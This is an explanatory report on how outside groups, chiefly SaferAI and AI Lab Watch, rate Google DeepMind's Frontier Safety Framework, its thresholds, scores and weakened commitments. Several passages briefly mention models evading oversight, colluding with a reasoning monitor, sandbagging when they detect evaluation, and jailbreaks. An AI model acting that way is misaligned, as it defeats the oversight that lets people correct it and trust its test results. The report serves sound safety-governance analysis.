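# Outside ratings of Google DeepMind's safety framework

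## Google DeepMind's framework and what outsiders rate

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will look for severe dangers in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. Such dangers include a model that gives practical help with a biological weapon, or one that its operators can no longer control. Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds the Gemini models, calls its document the Frontier Safety Framework. Several outside groups have graded this framework, or Google's safety conduct more broadly, along with those of other developers.

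Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and a summit in Seoul in May 2024 made them common enough to compare. Sixteen companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, agreeing to publish one. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind had published its framework only days earlier. Four more companies signed the commitments later, and twelve had published frameworks by the end of 2025, according to the survey's 2025 edition.

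According to Fortune (2025), the signatories also pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of safety evaluations, except for details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information. They also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks. Raters can therefore compare a dozen documents with roughly the same structure and check whether the signatories have kept their public promises.

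### Four versions in two years

Google DeepMind has published the framework four times.

- *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, of May 17, 2024, set the first danger thresholds, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.
- *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, of February 4, 2025, attached a recommended security level to each misuse threshold, made general release depend on an internal review of the safety argument, and added a section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control.
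- *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, of September 22, 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended the safety reviews to large deployments inside Google of models that could speed up AI research.
- *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, of April 17, 2026, added a lower tier of thresholds, raised the recommended security for misuse risks and brought in a short governance section.

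Version 3.1 was still the latest in early December 2026. It is at the top of Google DeepMind's own list of versions, and *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported its changes as news in late September. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), from October, assesses Gemini 4 Argon against the lower tier of thresholds, which first appeared in version 3.1.

Google DeepMind removed some details from its framework as it added others. In 2024 it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under version 3.1, it runs its process "as appropriate". The threshold for AI research no longer includes numbers either. Version 1.0 gave the example of a threefold gain in the pace of algorithmic progress, and version 2.0 gave a doubling of the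 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. Since version 3.0, the threshold has referred to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe the 3.0 definitions as "sharpened" to identify the threats that deserve the strictest handling. They have a point, since the newer misuse thresholds refer directly to expected harm, which the framework is meant to reduce. But an outsider has a much better chance of checking a threefold speed-up than "additional expected harm at severe scale".

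Google's wording on pausing also weakened. In version 1.0, Google wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests, if a model reached the warning marks before safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, the response plan "may" involve a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such sentence, though both still require internal approval before a model that has reached a danger threshold goes to outside users.

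### One model's path through version 3.1

The process in 3.1 has five steps. Google does most of the first, risk identification, before a model exists. It looks for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to lead to harm in that way. That set defines a critical capability level (CCL), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A tracked capability level (TCL), the new lower tier, marks a risk of "significant" but not severe harm.

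In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ML R&D for machine learning research and development.

| Threshold | What a model at this level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift TCL | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | None named |
| CBRN uplift CCL | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
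| Cyber uplift CCL | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation CCL (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None named |
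| ML R&D acceleration CCL | Has substantially sped up AI progress over historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D automation CCL | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind based the CBRN scenarios behind these lines on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgement. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain".

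The second step is to assess inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards. Before a model's first outside release, Google runs "early warning evaluations", tests that target the threat scenarios. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing time to see what people could build with it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. If a model crosses that threshold, a successor may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

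Alert thresholds and TCLs both lie below a CCL. Reaching an alert threshold means only that the CCL may be near, whereas a TCL marks a danger in its own right, which Google has to assess and reduce to an acceptable level. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reached the alert threshold for cyber risk but not the CCL, according to its model card (the document published with a model that reports its abilities, limits and safety tests), as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas.

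If the biology model crosses the CBRN alert threshold, Google examines it more closely, with outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The staff may find that the model has reached the CCL. If they instead decide that the CCL is still distant and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold.

The framework then calls for two kinds of mitigation. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can strip out the safeguards. For this CCL, Google recommends Security Level 2+, its own extension of the second level in a scale by RAND, an American research institute. The "plus" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google commits to the goals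 of RAND's levels but not to the specific measures RAND lists under them. Deployment measures apply to the model in use and include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, patching jailbreaks (prompts that get round the refusals) and verifying users.

In the fourth step, Google estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. That estimate is enough at a TCL, but at a CCL Google must also make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence might be test results showing that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks reliably enough that attackers are unlikely to succeed.

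Last, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the risk, with no numerical threshold to apply. Google concedes that its assessments will involve "some level of subjective analysis", and METR (2025) observed that nobody had an agreed way to determine an acceptable level of risk. The security condition is also looser than the table suggests, because Google can meet it by reaching the recommended level, by judging its existing security adequate, or by judging that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

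Two limits on the process matter for what raters find. First, for misuse risks, the approval requirement doesn't cover internal deployment (a company's use of a model inside its own organisation), so the biology model needs its deployment safeguards approved only if Google wants to release it to outsiders. For the ML R&D thresholds and the stealth TCL, the requirement does cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Second, an updated version of the model gets a new full assessment only if it has meaningfully new or stronger abilities and Google believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

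### Three passages that raters return to

In the overview, and again beside the security levels, Google DeepMind writes that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains the reasoning more fully and describes security as a collective-action problem. This argument is persuasive for theft. If a rival keeps an equally capable model behind weak security, a thief will target that model, and Google's stronger security will do little to protect the public. The argument is less persuasive for a model that works against its operators inside Google, where Google's own safeguards matter whatever other firms do. Google never writes that it will skip a safeguard because rivals do, but it phrases the security levels as advice to the whole field. A rater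 therefore has to decide whether that advice counts as a promise by Google itself.

Another passage lets Google consider, when judging a misuse risk, what other publicly available models can do and how well their makers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons, the extra risk from its own release "is likely low". This is often true of a single release, because a model that adds nothing to what an attacker can already get adds little danger. But if every company measures itself against the least guarded competitor, each release can look harmless while safeguards across the industry sink to the level of the weakest. In version 2.0, the comparison applied only to security levels, and only where the other models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it has also covered deployment safeguards, and that condition has been dropped.

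The governance section of 3.1 is three sentences long. In it, Google says it has a comprehensive internal structure, responsibilities allocated across the organisation, and legal, compliance and safety reviews with a route for escalation. Version 2.0 named three councils that could approve a response plan. One of them, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, was also to review periodically how the company carried out the framework. Version 3.0 had no governance section, and the one in 3.1 names nobody. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomes the update overall but points out that readers cannot tell from it who may block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. This gap is serious because the last step of the process is a judgement call.

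### Text, practice and model behaviour

All of this concerns the framework's wording. Outsiders can also rate what the company does and how its models behave in tests.

The framework's text is the easiest thing for outsiders to score, because anyone can read it and dispute the result. But that score doesn't measure how the company behaves, since a company can ignore a good framework or act carefully under a vague one.

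A rating based only on the framework's text can miss what Google does in practice. In spring 2025, weeks after publishing version 2.0, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune reported an apparent breach of the promises made in Seoul and elsewhere. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and then published a six-page card, which an AI governance expert called "meager". The framework's wording did not change, so a rater who scored only the text would have had no reason to lower the score. Such a rating can also miss conduct that favours Google. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, reported that at the end of September 2026 the company at first held back Gemini 4 Argon from the public, citing safety. A rater could give credit for that caution only by assessing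 Google's practice.

Behaviour means results, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists jailbreaks and whether it cheats on its tasks. Of the three, it is the closest to actual danger, and outsiders depend heavily on the developer to see it. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers jailbreak robustness and independent external testing, and it finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also covers whether the model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms, which would make the results unreliable.

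The main raters assess different things. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the written framework as a piece of risk management. Academic researchers, some at GovAI, have drawn up rubrics for grading the same kind of text. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, judged companies by what they had done. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores disclosure item by item, including disclosure of training data, in documents such as its *Google Transparency Report*. Other projects check whether companies have kept specific public promises. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade whole companies in its AI Safety Index. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the evidence for those grades, covers details such as whether a developer ran its final safety tests on the model version it released.

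## How SaferAI scores the written framework

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's framework a score of 20%, which ranked fifth among the twelve companies it rated and slightly above the median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind's score is for version 3.0 of the framework, because SaferAI finished its assessment before version 3.1 came out in April 2026.

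The table gives scores in per cent. G42 is an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The last row shows the peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
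| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Median of the twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

### From wording to percentages

SaferAI borrowed its criteria from industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, such as aviation and nuclear power. Its founder, Siméon Campos, and several colleagues had adapted those practices to advanced AI in an earlier paper, and SaferAI turned the result into 65 weighted criteria. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

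- Risk identification: how a company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and works out the steps by which a model could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether the company states the most risk it will accept, and sets measurable limits that follow from it.
- Risk treatment: what the safeguards are, and how the company checks that they work and keep working.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, who audits the process and what the board gets to see.

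SaferAI wrote a checklist for each criterion. For the first criterion on risk tolerance, for example, it looks for a clear statement of the most harm a company will accept in each area, using measures such as economic damage for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons. A company can meet this criterion by describing a scenario in words. Two further criteria require numbers, and SaferAI's example of a good answer for the stricter one is a limit such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

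SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the company never mentions the matter, and 10% means the company barely acknowledges it. A score of 25% means sparse details, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps. Comprehensive treatment gets 90%, and exemplary treatment gets 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision than distinguishing between two middling efforts.

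SaferAI scores a promise lower if it says "may" instead of "will". It reasons that a framework should commit a company to a course of action before a danger arrives, while staff, regulators and the public can still challenge it, and that discretionary language commits the company to very little. On some criteria, a company can make up for weak promises by having outsiders verify its work, because SaferAI scores the promises and the verification separately and counts the higher score.

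One researcher gave the initial scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed whether every score was well reasoned and consistent across companies. Together they read more than 100 pages of frameworks and published over 100,000 words of reasoning, along with suggestions for improvement and the passages they relied on, so anyone who disputes a score can look up the text used to support it. This openness is the best thing about the method, and most of the checks below would be impossible without it.

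### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Much of the scoring depends on two concepts from conventional risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how much danger a model poses, and a key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. A company sets a threshold for each. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the safeguards have to meet theirs before the company continues.

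For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the risk indicator could be how much better novices do at a set of laboratory planning tasks with the model than without it, and the company might set the threshold at a doubling of their success rate. The control indicator could be the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed, with a threshold of 1%. If the novices' success rate doubles, the company can't release the model until fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. The doubling is an invented figure, but the 1% is SaferAI's own example of the kind of number it wants. An outsider who had both results could tell whether the company had kept its rule.

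Google's critical capability levels serve as its risk thresholds. SaferAI gave them 25% as written descriptions and 10% as numerical thresholds, because phrases such as "severe scale" and "historical rates" don't specify exactly where the thresholds are. It noted that Google could put numbers on most of them. Eight of the twelve companies, including Google, got 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds.

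On the control side, SaferAI scores containment (protection of the model's weights against theft), deployment measures (protection against misuse) and assurance processes. The last covers evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it is able to, for example because researchers can detect deception inside it. No company scored above 10% for numerical deployment thresholds, meaning that none has publicly committed to a maximum jailbreak rate.

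### How the parts add up to 20%

Google's scores on the four dimensions are 22%, 21%, 27% and 12%, which average 20.5%. Calculating the overall score from the individual criteria, without intermediate rounding, gives about 20.4%, which SaferAI reports as 20%.

Each dimension is itself a weighted average. Within risk identification, coverage of known risks counts for 40%, the search for unknown risks for 20% and risk modelling for 40%. Google got 43%, 0% and 13% on these, so its score is:

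0.40 × 43 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 13 ≈ 22

Because SaferAI applies weights at several levels, each criterion has little effect on the total score. For example, one criterion asks for a policy of stopping work when safeguards fall short. It counts for 20% of a group, which makes up 65% of a dimension, which in turn makes up 25% of the total. The criterion therefore counts for about 3% of the total (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25). If Google raised its score on this criterion from 10% to 50%, the level of the best companies, its total would rise by 1.3 points. Many readers would give a firm promise to pause more weight than that.

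Google could gain far more points in governance. If it copied the best governance provisions that other rated companies have published and changed nothing else, its total would rise by about 16 points to 36%, overtaking Anthropic's 34%. The best provisions from other companies would score 75% in governance but only 39% in risk analysis. SaferAI suggests this is because AI companies can adopt board committees, risk officers and internal auditors, which have a long history in banking and aviation, while there may not yet be a sound way to quantify the risk from an AI model.

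### Where Google DeepMind scored best

Google did best against its competitors on security targets. It scored 63% for containment thresholds, the highest of the twelve companies, with G42 next at 45%. In version 3.0, Google had assigned one of RAND's security levels to each misuse and AI research threshold and explained each choice. It recommended level 3 for the threshold on accelerating AI research, arguing that thieves could use the stolen weights to develop even more powerful models. For biological and similar weapons, it recommended only level 2 because it considered the people such a model would help most to be poorly equipped to steal it.

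SaferAI gave Google 50% even for numerical security thresholds, because Google uses RAND's security levels, which describe attackers partly in figures. One class of attacker, for example, has several weeks and up to $10,000 to spend on an operation. Anthropic, with 10%, was the only other company to score above zero on this criterion. Google missed full marks because RAND writes "likely" where SaferAI wants a probability, and because Google set no security level for models that might work against their operators.

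Google scored 43% for coverage of known risks, second only to OpenAI's 63%. This score is the average of two others, one for the risks Google included and one for how it justified leaving others out. Google got 75% for the first. It was the only company to cover all four areas that SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. It also broke down the risk of losing control of a model into two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to understand its situation and get round oversight. Google got only 10% for the second, because it gave little justification for leaving out risks such as models that copy themselves to other computers.

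Google also scored highest, at 50%, for connecting its thresholds to an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. SaferAI credited its detailed list of what a safety case should consider, including how much the safeguards reduce risk, how widely Google will deploy the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. SaferAI marked Google down because it states no level of confidence or margin of error, counts rival models' weaker safeguards in its own favour, and makes the safety case only after a model has shown the dangerous ability.

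SaferAI is right to object to the timing. A company that writes its safety case when a finished model is waiting for release has a strong motive to find the case adequate. If it had said beforehand what evidence would be enough, it would find it harder to talk itself into a release. But nobody can test safeguards on a model that doesn't exist yet, so a safety case written in advance could only set out what evidence would be needed.

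On risks from the model itself, Google scored 22% for assurance processes, behind only OpenAI's 30% and above the median of 6%. Its score was helped by half marks for acknowledging that such processes rest on assumptions. For the first level of instrumental reasoning, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. SaferAI points out that this works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing and the monitor and the model don't collude. Google had not spelled out those assumptions. For the second level, where such monitoring is no longer enough, Google said only that it was researching the problem.

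### Where it scored worst

Google got 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It promises to reduce the risk of "severe harm" to an "acceptable" level but defines neither term. For misalignment, where the model itself is the danger, version 3.0 had no acceptance criteria because Google called those thresholds exploratory. Other companies were more specific. Meta got 75% on the verbal part of this criterion for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI got 50% for naming more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. No company combined a severity with a probability, so Google's low score is partly an industry-wide failure.

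SaferAI gave Google 0% for its search for unknown risks. SaferAI wants companies to have people examine a new model before release for dangers that aren't on any list, and it found no such process in Google's framework. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this measure, and none scored above 10%. Google writes that it continues to assess whether other areas might hold severe risks, but it doesn't describe how.

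The 10% for how often Google tests its models is more damning, because its framework used to aim for regular intervals. Version 1.0's targets were almost the same as those of Naver, a South Korean internet company that got 90% for promising to evaluate its systems every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. By version 3.0, Google would reassess a released model only if it gained new or stronger abilities. SaferAI objects that by the time anyone notices a jump in ability, it may be too large for the safeguards to catch up.

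Google's 10% for its pause policy seems harsh. SaferAI is right that Google makes no clear commitment to pause development. But Google requires internal approval before outside release, which is a kind of hold on deployment, and SaferAI's own checklist accepts a pause in "development and/or deployment". SaferAI wanted Google to state outright that it would stop if the safeguards fell short. Companies with vaguer rules got 25%, which would have been reasonable for Google too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all got 50%, although xAI promises only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

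### Governance

Google's 12% for governance is the third lowest of the twelve, above only Magic, an AI coding company, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses. On eight of the twenty governance criteria Google got nothing. SaferAI found no mention of:

- named owners for each risk;
- a management committee for risk;
- steps to take after an incident;
- an executive risk officer;
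- people with the task of challenging management;
- a central risk team;
- a board committee that oversees risk decisions;
- protection for staff who report violations.

Google got 10% each for internal and external audit. It commits to checking its own adherence to the framework at least once a year, but doesn't say who will do this or how independent they will be. Involving outside experts is optional. Its highest governance scores were 50%, for tracking risks, sharing information and having a procedure for release decisions. Six companies got 75% for release decisions because they also explain who decides and on what basis.

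Google belongs to a listed company with its own board and auditors, so somebody there must do this kind of work. It got zeros because it hasn't connected that work to the framework in writing. Microsoft got 50% for internal audit, the top score, largely for stating that its framework comes under the company's general governance, "including independent internal audit". Google could easily have added a similar sentence if it were true. The omission is still a weakness, because a reader can't tell whether Google's ordinary corporate controls apply to a decision about a dangerous model.

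Version 3.1 has not ended criticism of Google's governance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, recommends that Google establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It adds that outsiders still can't see which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. These points match SaferAI's complaints almost word for word, perhaps partly because the Index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its headings for safety frameworks. An edition announced a year earlier in Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025) also included SaferAI's own grades. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked independently.

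### Commitments that SaferAI says Google weakened

Google released version 3.0 during SaferAI's study, so the researchers compared it with version 2.0. They list five changes that lowered scores. Three are already familiar from the framework's history: vaguer danger thresholds, the disappearance of the named councils, and wider use of comparisons with rival models.

The threshold for AI research lost its figure, and other thresholds also became vaguer. Version 2.0 had separate thresholds for two kinds of help with cyberattacks, and version 3.0 has only one. The older CBRN definition mentioned concrete things a model might help with, including scientific protocols with both peaceful and military uses. The newer one refers to "uplift in reference scenarios", but Google doesn't publish those scenarios.

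The remaining two changes affect what happens after release. In version 2.0, Google listed the evidence it would use to check that safeguards were still working: misuse incidents, continued testing, monitoring statistics and new threat analysis. Version 3.0 uses only the general term "post-market monitoring". Version 2.0 also said that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming (attempts by testers to break the safeguards) and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". This is the clearest loss of the five changes, because it made a duty optional without making the framework more precise elsewhere.

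SaferAI overstates one point when it writes that version 2.0 contained no provision for weighing a model's risk against that of competitors' models. Version 2.0 had a narrower provision of this kind, which Google widened in version 3.0.

SaferAI also considers three changes since version 1.0 to have weakened the framework: Google DeepMind added an argument about collective action, removed a target date for putting the framework into practice, and dropped the fixed testing intervals.

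The researchers acknowledge that a company may drop a promise because it has learned that the promise was a bad one, or simplify a public document while tightening its internal rules. They object that Google published no log of changes with reasons, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened. They contrast this with Anthropic, which in February 2026 removed a commitment to pause unilaterally but explained its reasons at length. Google's staff did offer a reason for the new thresholds when they described them as "sharpened", but such a general description is much less useful than a list of what was removed and why.

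### The score over time

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, ranked Google second, ahead of OpenAI. The second edition, published in July 2025, gave Google 20%, behind Anthropic (35%), OpenAI (33%) and Meta (22%). Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI was by then applying its 65 criteria to frameworks from 2025. News coverage treated Google's lower score as a decline.

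SaferAI's 2024 scores can't be compared directly with its later ones, because it changed what it rated. In 2024 it looked at everything a company made public, including research papers and the reports that come with new models. Since 2025 it has scored only the framework. SaferAI gives three reasons for the change. A framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. Reports on models vary greatly in depth, even within one company. Some companies also publish far more than others, which could favour large companies.

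Google is large and publishes a lot of research, so the narrower rule probably lowered its score more than most companies' scores. Part of the drop may still reflect a weaker framework, because Google had removed some promises since version 1.0. The published scores don't show how much each effect contributed.

After version 3.0 came out, SaferAI rescored the affected criteria, and Google again got 20%. The new version weakened five passages, but the four criteria that SaferAI names in connection with them carry only about 7% of the weight. A 25-point drop on each would have lowered Google's overall score by less than two points. Version 3.0 also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. The criterion for coverage is worth 5% of the total, so Google probably regained much of what it lost.

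Version 3.1 would probably not change the total much either. SaferAI marked Google down for having a single threshold in most areas, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have graded ones. The new tracked capability levels partly address this. If they raised Google's score on that criterion from 25% to 50%, the total would rise by about half a point.

Small differences between companies' scores deserve little attention, because rescoring alone seems able to move a total by a point. Between July 2025 and the later study, Anthropic's score went from 35% to 34% and Meta's from 22% to 21%, although SaferAI reports that only Google and xAI updated their frameworks while it was working. Meta leads Google by just one point, because it makes more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. Raters who look beyond the framework put Google ahead, and even under SaferAI's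 own criteria, a more generous reading of the rule on pausing could reverse the order.

### How far the number can be trusted

SaferAI takes the text at face value and admits that this can mislead, since a company may be more careful in private than in its framework, or may promise more than it does. SaferAI's example of the second is xAI, which committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Google is an example of the first. SaferAI gave it 50% for sharing test results, noting that Google only "aims" to inform governments in certain cases and makes no commitment to the public. The score doesn't count the detailed safety reports Google has published on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon.

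SaferAI replies that it chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score probably means that the framework describes inadequate risk management. This has some merit, since a company can quietly stop doing whatever it never promised to do. The reply is weaker where the law gives companies a reason to be vague. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, which can include a developer breaking its own published commitments. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "may" to "will", whatever the engineers intend. SaferAI accepts that detailed promises create legal exposure, but considers this accountability the purpose of a framework.

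SaferAI also scores whether a company describes a process and in how much detail, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well even if it set a precise danger threshold far too high, or promised an outside audit and then hired auditors who lacked expertise or independence. SaferAI concedes that its method can't detect such failings, since that would take internal documents and data on how the safeguards perform. Google's best score, 63%, was for tying security levels to its thresholds, but that score is little evidence of whether level 2 was enough for a model that could help with biological weapons. Google raised that recommendation to 2+ in version 3.1, which arguably did more for safety than many changes of wording would, but might add almost nothing to its score.

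SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational and says that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Nobody has shown that a score of 100% is possible, so Google's 20% is not comparable to a failing exam grade. The peer ceiling of 54% is a useful comparison because it includes only things that companies have already put in writing. Google's score is little more than a third of that ceiling.

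The ceiling also has a weakness, which SaferAI points out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five (Google among them) that lead in model capabilities. Ambitious promises are easier to make when a company's models are far from the danger thresholds, since it may never have to keep them. The provisions might also conflict, or fail to transfer from one company to another. The ceiling therefore reflects what companies have been willing to write down, and is only a rough indication of what a leading developer could carry out.

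Every score involves judgement, as SaferAI acknowledges, and reasonable people could disagree on whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. To address this, several SaferAI researchers reviewed the scores until disagreements were minimal, and SaferAI published its reasons. But reviewers who start from a colleague's score may be reluctant to change it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who scored the text separately.

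The published reasons also contain some mistakes. SaferAI praises Google in its summary for the number of councils involved in its decisions and names the three from version 2.0, but elsewhere in the study it marks Google down because version 3.0 no longer names them. In its notes on known risks, SaferAI lists harmful manipulation as covered and then says persuasion is excluded. These look like leftovers from scoring the older version. Two of Google's subtotals are also slightly off. The key risk indicators subtotal is listed as 24%, but the scores and weights beneath it give 21%, and the assurance processes subtotal is listed as 22% but should be 24%. None of these mistakes changes the overall score, which is still 20% when recalculated from the individual criteria.

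SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because it helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third. It discloses this beside G42's results. Google's score is unaffected, because SaferAI marks each framework against the checklist and not against the other companies. Google's rank would change from fifth of twelve to fourth of eleven if G42 were left out. G42 also has the highest score on a few criteria, most notably for its management risk committee, and these scores raise the peer ceiling by about a point and a half. Google would still be more than thirty points below the ceiling without them.

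## How AI Lab Watch weighed Google DeepMind's actions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, scored companies on their conduct as well as their plans. He listed actions that he thought would lower the risk of a catastrophe from future AI, then looked for public evidence that each company was taking them. In its July 13, 2025 scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind 21%, behind Anthropic with 27% and ahead of OpenAI with 17%. Meta got 5%, xAI and Microsoft got 3% each, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek got 1%.

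Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The July scores predate version 3.0 of the framework, Gemini 3 Pro and Google's later releases.

### How the points add up

A company's total is again a weighted average, this time of seven category scores. In the table, points are percentage points of Google's total, and all other figures are percentages.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Points for Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
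|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 29 | 7.8 | 44 | 32 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 8 | 1.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 56 | 7.8 | 68 | 37 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 4 | 0.5 | 12 | 5 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Sharing risk information | 8 | 13 | 1.0 | 35 | 32 |
| Planning | 6 | 26 | 1.6 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 21 | 21.0 | 27 | 17 |

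Research accounts for 37% of Google's total score, although it carries only 14% of the weight. Risk assessment accounts for about as much of the score. The other five categories together carry 59% of the weight but add just over five points. Research also accounts for most of Google's lead over OpenAI, which would be about one point if research were excluded.

Google scored highest of the seven companies on scheming, extreme security and planning. But it scored only 8% on scheming and 5% on extreme security, areas where Stein-Perlman thought all the companies were doing almost nothing.

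### Whether Google's test results support its safety claims

For risk assessment, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to test whether their models have dangerous abilities, or how close they are to having them. He also wanted companies to run experiments on uplift, meaning how much a model helps people cause harm, and to prepare to check how models behave when the stakes are high.

In 2025 he started a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis (AISafetyClaims.org), to examine whether companies' published results justify their safety claims. His announcement, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, closely examines the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the card, Google reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the CCL. The model had apparently triggered the alert by solving 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set of tests.

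Stein-Perlman thought the cyber tests themselves were good, but he suspected poor elicitation, meaning that Google hadn't got the model to show its full ability. Google had cut off internet access during some of the challenges for security reasons, and it mentioned no other tools in the card. He expected that the model would already do much better with better software around it. He also complained that Google didn't say what result would count as reaching the CCL, or how the model compared with people.

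Stein-Perlman (2025) soon softened his view of the cyber results. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on June 9, he accepted that the scores were low enough to suggest the model wasn't dangerous. He still complained about the missing threshold. This was always the stronger complaint because anyone can confirm it by reading the card, whereas the charge of poor elicitation was partly a guess about work Google hadn't described. He had also heard that Google gave the model at least ten attempts at each cyber task, which would answer some of the elicitation charge.

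The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a result. A model that succeeds on one try in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. On its only test of AI research ability, Google first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman prefers the second method because real users can try again and keep the best answer. That is reasonable for programming, where a user can often run the code to see whether it works, but less convincing for a novice trying to make a pathogen, who may be unable to tell a good protocol from a bad one.

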